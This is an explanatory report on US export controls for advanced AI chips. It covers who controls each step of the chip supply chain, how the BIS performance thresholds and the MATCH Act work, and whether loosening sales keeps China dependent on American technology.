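# Export controls on advanced chips: does loosening them keep countries' chip supplies interdependent?

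## Who makes advanced chips, and what does it mean for countries to be entangled?

An advanced chip, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models in data centers. Examples include Nvidia's H200, which is American, and Huawei's Ascend series, which is Chinese. An export control is a rule against sending an item to certain places or buyers, or giving them access to it, without a government license. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has mostly tightened these rules, but since 2025 it has also loosened some, allowing more exports of controlled items.

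Some argue that loosening export controls keeps China buying from American and Taiwanese suppliers. Washington would then keep its leverage, meaning the ability to change another country's behavior by threatening to cut off what it depends on, and everyone would have more to lose from a war. Others argue that China will end that dependence anyway, so each sale only adds to China's computing power. The two sides disagree about whether loosening preserves supply entanglement, in which countries need each other's products to make or use chips, so breaking the link hurts all of them.

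No country makes advanced chips alone, so some entanglement exists. An industry executive told the working group behind *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing* (Schell, Diamond and Ellis) that the inputs of one finished chip may cross national borders hundreds of times. Whether one country needs another depends on what happens at each step of production.

### One chip, from design to data center

To design the H200, Nvidia's engineers in the United States describe the chip in code. Design software then turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it against the manufacturer's rules. A recent "3-nanometer" process has more than 25,000 such rules (smaller numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing). According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), three companies hold over 85% of the $18 billion design software industry: Synopsys and Cadence, both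 American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned with American roots. Synopsys alone has over 90% of the market for the program that checks a chip's timing. An engineer who swaps one program for a rival's must rerun every later step, and manufacturers require particular checking tools before they accept a design. Design software is therefore a chokepoint, a step that one or very few suppliers control and that is hard to replace.

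Chip design itself is harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths, while the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. The second figure comes without a stated basis. It probably leaves out the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, and those are growing fast. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. (An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.)

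So an American cloud company has real alternatives to Nvidia, but a Chinese buyer has fewer, because most of the alternatives are American too. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers the five designers behind the large majority of the world's AI computing power: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The US government can restrict sales by all of them except Huawei, so competition among the other four does little to reduce its control over China's supply.

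The next link is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines using it. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML only in older types. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists €32.7 billion in sales, 535 machines sold and 5,100 suppliers. This is the tightest chokepoint in the chain, partly because a rival would have to rebuild much of that supplier network as well as the machine. Chipmakers also need equipment to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, and they buy most of it from American and Japanese companies.

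A foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, puts these machines to work. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200's processor. How dominant TSMC looks depends on where an analyst draws the market's edge:

- Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to take 44% of a broad market in 2026, one that also takes in companies manufacturing their own chips.
- Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the narrower foundry market, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry.
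- For the most advanced processors alone, Schell and colleagues put the figure above 90%, on data from 2021 to 2023.

Leading-edge manufacturing is the narrowest market and the one that matters most for AI chips. It remains a chokepoint, though TSMC's monopoly there may be weakening. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But these were the two companies' own products, and Counterpoint still sees Samsung's yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, as the obstacle to winning outside customers.

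A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so the H200 carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and the American company Micron's at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). CXMT of China had reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, but it does not appear in the HBM ranking.

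Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (reported by 권 in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). The change would make little difference to a buyer worried about relying on one country, since both companies are South Korean. New memory plants are unlikely to bring relief soon, because Counterpoint expects most of the large ones to start production only in 2028 (reported by 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

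Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method it calls CoWoS. In March 2026, Zeng reported a target of 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging is a chokepoint mainly because capacity is short. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists packaging, memory and manufacturing capacity among the things that have not kept up with demand. Other packaging companies already take TSMC's overflow, so this chokepoint should be easier to relieve than lithography.

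Finally, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the finished chips in servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. Dell and Supermicro of the United States also sell servers. Server assembly is not a chokepoint, because many firms in several countries can do it and a buyer who loses one supplier can find another.

The servers then go to data centers, whose ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute concentration is how unevenly AI computing power is spread among countries or companies. It differs from supplier concentration, which is how few companies or countries supply a given product. A policy can raise one while lowering the other. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips to China, its share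 of supply might rise while the world's computing power became more evenly spread.

### Why trade volume is a poor measure

Trade totals alone don't show how entangled countries are, because they don't show how many suppliers could provide the same goods. Schell and colleagues report that China bought $193 billion of the $556 billion of semiconductors sold worldwide in 2021, but that figure doesn't separate chips that a dozen suppliers sell from chips with a single source. A country can depend heavily on even a small purchase if only one supplier sells the product.

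Dependence here means how much a country would lose, and for how long, if a foreign supplier stopped selling. The total loss can be roughly estimated by multiplying the foreign share of supply, the number of months needed to replace that supply, and the loss in each month until then.

Suppose a country's factories make $1 billion of AI servers a month using two imported inputs, power equipment and design software. They spend forty times as much on the equipment as on the software.

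| | Power equipment | Design software |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | $200 million | $5 million |
| Foreign share of supply | 100% | 75% |
| Output lost per month if all supply stopped | $500 million | $400 million |
| Months needed to replace foreign supply | 1 | 24 |
| Total loss from a foreign cutoff | $500 million | $7.2 billion |

With these invented figures, the cheap input creates about fourteen times as much dependence as the expensive one. The arithmetic assumes that losses rise in proportion to the missing share and that nobody keeps a stockpile. The actual chip industry has a similar mismatch between price and importance. SEMI, an industry association, put the design software industry's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The ten largest foundries took in $53.49 billion in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49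 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), but they would have few new advanced designs to make without design software.

An H200 chip already running in a data center keeps running after exports stop, and so does a lithography machine for as long as its owner can find parts and service. Buying these durable goods is therefore partly a way to stockpile in case the seller stops supplying them. Most design software, by contrast, now comes on time-limited licenses, and a customer who stops paying loses access.

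The other complication works against the country that is cut off, because its share of the world's computing power shrinks as other countries add chips. Computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a country that added no chips for two years would see its share fall to about an eleventh of what it had been, even if every chip it owned kept working.

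### Lopsided dependence

Countries are entangled only if each depends on the other, and the dependence is rarely equal. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study prompted by Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that this inequality gives the less dependent state power. It gains influence when its partner profits greatly from the trade and would find adjusting to its loss long and painful. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria took about one percent of Germany's, so stopping the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman added that people who live off the trade will press their own government to keep the partner happy. Exporters can put the same pressure on the selling country's government.

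ASML's business with China is somewhat like this. Chinese buyers took 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024, by Tom's Hardware's count, so a complete break would hurt the Dutch company. But ASML also ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. Those orders would only partly make up for lost Chinese sales, because some may be Chinese themselves and customers elsewhere want a different mix of machines. Still, ASML could probably find other buyers sooner than China could find a comparable supplier.

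The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye added time to the analysis in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the harm an outside shock does to a country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has done what it can to adapt. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable. In the invented server industry, missing power equipment costs $500 million in the first month after a cutoff and missing software costs $300 million, so the industry is more sensitive to losing the equipment. Over two years, however, the missing software costs more, which makes the industry more vulnerable to losing it. A threat based only on sensitivity weakens as soon as the target finds another supplier, so lasting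 leverage requires the target to be vulnerable.

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly had pairs of countries in mind. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) looks instead at global networks, and argues that they tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone must use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to exercise it, can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's leading case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

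The chip supply chain has several such hubs, and the ability to monitor buyers through them gets less attention than the ability to cut buyers off. Kundojjala and colleagues point out that design software vendors track usage by tool and by engineer, often in more detail than their customers do. A government with authority over a vendor could learn a lot from these records about who is designing what. It would lose that source of information about a customer that switched to a supplier in its own country.

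This authority is divided among several governments, however. The United States has jurisdiction over Synopsys, Cadence and Nvidia, but the Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, and South Korea over SK Hynix and Samsung, even where American rules reach some of their sales. The United States also depends on foreign manufacturers. It designs most leading-edge processors, but Schell and colleagues put its share of chip manufacturing at 12%, down from 37% in 1999, and both it and China have long relied on Taiwan's factories. Other countries also depend to some extent on China, where much of the world's chip testing and device assembly takes place.

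Farrell and Newman also expected targeted states to look for ways around the hubs. Every use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to replace it, and they may start at the first credible threat. It is unclear whether renewed sales would remove that reason. The answer may also depend on what is sold, since buyers of finished chips, rented computing time and chipmaking machines need different things afterward. This leaves open which kinds of loosening would deepen dependence, whose dependence they would deepen, and for how long.

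## How do the US controls work, and what do they cover?

The United States can loosen its export controls by raising the performance level at which a chip needs a license, approving more license applications, taking a company off a blacklist or exempting a whole country. These changes let different goods through to different buyers, so their effects on dependence can differ.

The legal authority for the controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. The previous export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept its rules in force by declaring national emergencies. Under the new act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list items, require licenses for them, and forbid exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country.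 It can also change its rules without asking for comments first. It did so in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers about eight more months to apply for a special status.

Some companies have asked for more warning before new controls take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that delaying its 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

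### From a chip to a license

Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan and a company in Beijing wants to buy it. The seller must first work out whether American law applies to the chip. American law covers goods that are in the United States or come from there. It also covers foreign goods if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25% (the "de minimis" level). A chip straight from a Taiwanese factory might fall under neither rule.

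The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad. Under the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule can cover an item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of US technology or software. Engineers design nearly all advanced chips with American software, and every leading foundry uses American equipment, so almost any advanced chip in the world meets one of these conditions. The bureau has written several versions of the rule, and each adds a further condition about the item's destination, buyer or use.

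The seller then looks the chip up on the Commerce Control List. AI chips are in entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Entries that begin with 3B cover equipment for making electronics, while 3D and 3E cover the related software and know-how. Each entry lists reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether the seller needs a license. The main reason for 3A090 is "regional stability," which applies to China and some other destinations.

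A license requirement isn't always a ban, because BIS may review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. In 2022, BIS chose a presumption of denial for most AI chip sales to China. Officials can therefore loosen the controls quietly by approving more applications without changing any technical threshold, as they later did for Nvidia's H200.

The controls also depend on who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, universities and institutes that it has specific reasons to consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers often need a license to supply listed buyers with goods that other buyers could get without one. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so it is easier to impose a listing than to lift one as part of a deal. In September 2025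 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the rule that November.

BIS can also skip the general rules and notify a single company that it needs a license. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025, when it restricted the H20, a chip that the published thresholds allowed. The power extends beyond hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced AI models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

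### ZTE and Huawei

Shortly before the 2018 act, the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, showed how much damage American controls could do. ZTE had shipped American goods to Iran and North Korea and pleaded guilty in 2017. In April 2018 BIS found that the company had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and barred it from receiving American exports for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened, and in July BIS lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, new leadership and outside compliance monitors. ZTE accepted these terms because it was vulnerable in Keohane and Nye's sense, meaning that it couldn't replace its suppliers in time.

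Huawei had more ways around the controls. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, which stopped American companies from supplying it without a license. But Huawei designed its own processors, and TSMC could keep making them in Taiwan because they contained little American content. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips from other designers until August, when BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying the company in September.

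American officials learned that they could control a Taiwanese factory's output through the tools it uses, and that when a rule is narrow, buyers turn to whatever it doesn't cover.

### The line for AI chips

By 2022 BIS no longer thought that naming companies was enough. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" seeks to remove barriers between civilian and military industry, and BIS argued that this made it hard to tell what a Chinese buyer would do with a chip. The October 2022 rule therefore covered the whole country. BIS also applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including several supercomputing centers. It noted that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, where ordinary controls did little to stop them. One of the 28 organizations, the National University of Defense Technology,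 had used American processors in supercomputers that US officials linked to nuclear weapons work.

For AI chips, the 2022 rule had two criteria, and a chip needed a license only if it met both:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

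Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, scored 4,992 and had a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia only had to slow the connection to avoid the controls. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as basically the A100 and H100 with slower connections. Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around this, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did with a few thousand H800s.

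In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips outside its original rule could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. It dropped the test for connection speed and defined two new measures:

**Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP hardly changes. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another number format.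 If the TPP differs between formats, the highest one counts. The formula ignores sparsity, a shortcut that raises advertised speeds by skipping zeros.

The applicable die area is the area of the processor's silicon, if its transistors are the modern, non-planar type. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get around a TPP limit with many small chips. For example, four processors with a TPP of 4,000 each would together exceed an H100's TPP, though each is below the 4,800 threshold. If each has an area of 400 square millimeters, its density is 10, which shows that the design is advanced even though the chip is small.

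BIS then combined the measures in two tiers:

| Tier | A chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP is at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2 but under 5.92 |

Exporting an upper-tier data center chip to China required a license, with a presumption of denial. Sellers of lower-tier data center chips could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether it objected. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP was under 4,800, so most gaming hardware was exempt.

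Nvidia responded with three more chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. The next table applies the formulas to them, using speeds for 16-bit operations without sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
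| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Below both tiers |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Below both tiers |

The three Chinese versions are each just below a different limit. The H20 is 32 points below the TPP threshold of 2,400, while the L20 is just under a density of 3.2 and the L2 just under a TPP of 1,600. The H20 also had to be large, because the same performance on a die of 700 square millimeters would have given a density of 3.4 and put the chip in the lower tier. Nvidia avoided this by using the H100's big die with much of its processing power disabled.

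Nvidia left the H20's memory fast because neither formula includes memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip must read roughly the whole model from memory for every token (a word or part of a word). If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, memory speed would limit an H20 to about 57 tokens per second and an H100 to about 48. Training depends much more on arithmetic, which the H100 does nearly seven times as fast.

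The 2023 thresholds restricted training AI models much more than running them. That distinction may have made sense when most computing power went into training, but it became less useful as companies began to use more of it to run models. The thresholds also apply to each chip, and no rule capped how many a Chinese company could buy. It could match one H100's TPP with seven H20s, though it would pay more for chips, electricity and networking.

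The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, after BIS saw reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. License applications for these countries generally had a presumption of approval, but companies headquartered in China faced the presumption of denial wherever they operated. Renting chips in someone else's data center remained largely outside the controls until November 19, 2026. Since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

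### Memory, foundries and the rest of the world

Restricting Nvidia's chips gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) therefore added HBM to the control list that December. Memory needs a license if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this threshold generally allows HBM2, an older standard, and restricts everything from HBM2e onward.

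The memory rule doesn't apply to HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. So a South Korean company could supply HBM for an H20 bound for China but needed a license to sell similar memory separately to a Chinese chip designer. The exemption favored imports of finished chips over Chinese production. Someone who wants to preserve China's dependence might welcome that, though the exemption didn't limit the computing power of the finished chips.

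The controls also had a gap at the foundries, which see a chip's design but may not know who will end up with the chips. In 2024 processors from TSMC turned up in Huawei's AI chips, apparently after another company had ordered them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added new checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. They must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, which they can do by dealing with an approved designer or packaging company, or with an "authorized" designer that meets certain conditions. The rule shifts the burden of proof from the Bureau to the manufacturer and makes TSMC and its competitors somewhat like inspectors for the American government, a modest case of the monitoring power that Farrell and Newman described.

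The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, went much further. With it BIS set out to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large groups of AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limits.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on their total purchases.
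- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

The standard cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Governments could raise it by making security agreements with the United States, and trusted cloud companies could build more under separate limits. This was the only rule in the series that directly limited total computing power. It would also have affected where compute was concentrated by steering the largest data centers toward the United States and its closest partners.

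Critics, including Nvidia, argued that the caps would push middle-tier countries toward Chinese suppliers. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Some of the rule's wording seems to remain in the regulations, since a copy that CustomsMobile last checked on August 26, 2026, still has instructions for countries with "a per-country TPP allocation."

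### Why equipment controls need allies

Controls on chips reduce China's computing power almost at once, while controls on chipmaking equipment reduce what Chinese factories can make for years afterward. BIS stated in 2022 that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself harm American interests, so the equipment controls are meant directly to limit China's self-sufficiency. Loosening the controls on chips but not on equipment would therefore be a very different policy from loosening both.

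The 2022 rule restricted equipment in three ways. First, it added certain advanced machines to the control list. Second, it required a license for any item subject to American export law, however simple, if the seller knew it was for a Chinese plant making advanced chips (for processors, roughly the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or newer). Third, it required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before supporting such a plant, even with foreign goods. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese factories within days.

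These measures affected the main American suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, more than ASML in the Netherlands or Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The United States could restrict AI chips largely alone because its own companies designed nearly all the good ones. But a Chinese factory could replace some American equipment with Japanese machines, and no American company sells the lithography machines it needs. Controls by the United States alone would have cost American companies sales without denying China the machines. In 2023, BIS wrote that it shared commenters' concerns about controls that put only American companies at a disadvantage.

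The Dutch government had been withholding permission for ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. After talks with Washington, Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. These use deep ultraviolet light and can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints some layers in several passes. In 2024 the Dutch added two older immersion models.

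BIS expanded its own equipment controls in December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists 24 more types of machine, three types of software and 140 new names on the Entity List. BIS also claimed authority over many machines that foreign companies make abroad. According to Faegre Drinker (2024), the rule can cover a foreign machine if just one component came from a plant using equipment based on American technology. Almost any modern machine contains a chip, and almost any chip comes from such a plant. But BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls, so in effect it claimed this authority without yet using it on them.

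The allied rules still don't match. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, including models the companies can no longer sell there. Those machines keep running despite a ban on new sales, but would gradually wear down if servicing were also banned.

The proposed MATCH Act would replace persuasion with a deadline. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work as follows:

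1. Within 60 days, US officials would list the equipment and Chinese factories that the act covers.
2. Allied governments would have 150 days from the act's passage to adopt countrywide controls on that equipment, and to stop companies from supplying or servicing the listed factories. Officials could extend this once, by up to 90 days.
3. If an ally didn't comply, the United States would impose the controls on that country's equipment itself.

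The bill would lower the de minimis level to zero for shipments to the listed factories, so any controlled American content would bring a machine under American law. It would also let officials restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components. That could be a strong threat against ASML, because it makes the light sources for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego.

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American companies face restrictions that their competitors escape. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complained that the present system "puts American companies last." The bill would narrow that gap, but if Washington overrides the Dutch and Japanese governments, Dutch and Japanese companies would gain a reason to remove American parts and software from their machines. The hardest components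 to replace could take many years, so the danger to American control is probably greater in the long run.

In June, a House amendment narrowed the bill to "key chokepoint" equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, lawmakers moved to put it and two other chip measures into the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that support grew in December after a hearing with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

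The defense bill's text, released on December 8, included a softened MATCH Act, and the House had yet to vote on the bill. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that the act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. He added that the legislation would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, for 18 months. It would also direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which would put that kind of control into law. Another measure would give Congress power over advanced chip exports.

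A law would be harder to loosen than a regulation. According to ChinaTalk, no later president could reverse the original MATCH Act's controls alone, though that version would expire after five years. Controls set by law would be more credible as a long-term barrier but less useful in bargaining, because a president could no longer offer to lift them in return for a concession.

### From a lead to a ceiling

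BIS gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 controls. It wanted to limit China's access to computing power that it could use to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and gather intelligence. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. None of these aims requires China to keep buying chips from American companies.

American policy earlier tolerated sales of fairly advanced technology as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this "sliding scale" approach outdated and argued that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. The rule that followed three weeks later put this into practice by setting a fixed ceiling, so the best chip that China may buy no longer improves along with everyone else's.

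Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data center chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a policy of keeping China four years behind would hold the speed gap at about sevenfold. A fixed ceiling set at today's best chip would produce no gap at first, but the gap would reach about elevenfold after five years and keep growing.

The US has lowered and then raised its limit on the performance of chips sold to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300, its most powerful chip of 2025, with the best chip it could sell to China without special permission. Under the 2022 rule, the B300's TPP was 3.54 times as high. Later thresholds widened the gap to 23.6 times, and permission to sell the H200 brought it back to 3.54. The gap was smaller per dollar, with the B300 offering 5.16 times the H20's TPP and 2.57 times the H200's. A Chinese company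 with enough money, electricity and space would therefore have lost less than the chip-by-chip comparison suggests, if it could buy as many chips as it wanted.

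## Why might selling more chips keep China dependent, and why might it not?

When the Trump administration moved in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack," meaning the chips and the software and services that run on them. *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the decision by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that officials were echoing Nvidia's argument that American chips are better than Chinese ones, so selling them deepens China's dependence and leaves Huawei less room to grow.

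Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that export controls make China less dependent on American chips. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks they encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out. In 2026 Huang said that China's chip industry was "doing quite well, because we've evacuated that market," as reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so companies need foreign sales to fund their research.

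These advocates would sell China good chips but keep some limits. Huang has said that China shouldn't have Nvidia's latest chips. ITIF argues that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," so it would keep the controls on the advanced equipment used to make chips.

### How hard is it to leave Nvidia's software?

Most AI developers use libraries of ready-made code for operations such as multiplying large matrices, rather than writing instructions for the chip themselves. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, includes many such libraries, which the company has refined for nearly two decades. A team that switches to Huawei has to replace that code with equivalents for Huawei's platform, CANN, and check that its models still run correctly and fast enough. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* accepts that this creates some lock-in, but argues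 that it won't last.

The cost of switching is mostly upfront, so it matters less to big buyers. Suppose switching costs $20 million in engineering and then saves 10% on chips. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips would recover the cost in two years, while one that spends $5 million a year would take forty. Lock-in should be weakest among the few large companies that buy most of the chips. If one of them publishes its replacement code, smaller companies can skip much of the work.

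DeepSeek has done roughly that. On September 30, 2026, it released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including TileLang, a language it presents as an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, reports DeepSeek's statement that the tools match its earlier ones for Nvidia chips one for one, and that they came close to the hardware's performance limits in several key tests. DeepSeek had first proved TileLang on Nvidia hardware, so access to American chips helped it develop a tool for replacing them. In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

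Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. This forecast covers only one unusually capable lab, and difficulties with training may slow this shift. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference (running finished models) but were struggling with training, which is more complex. Their success at inference weakens the case for selling China inference chips to create lock-in. These chips include the H20 and the RTX PRO 5500, a newer permitted product that Chinese companies plan to use mainly for inference. The case is stronger for the H200, which can train large models.

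Just Security points out that two American labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, started on Nvidia's chips and later moved most of their work to chips from Amazon or Google. This suggests that a good lab can overcome the software barrier. But both labs had excellent chips to move to, so their experience is little evidence of whether Huawei's hardware is good enough.

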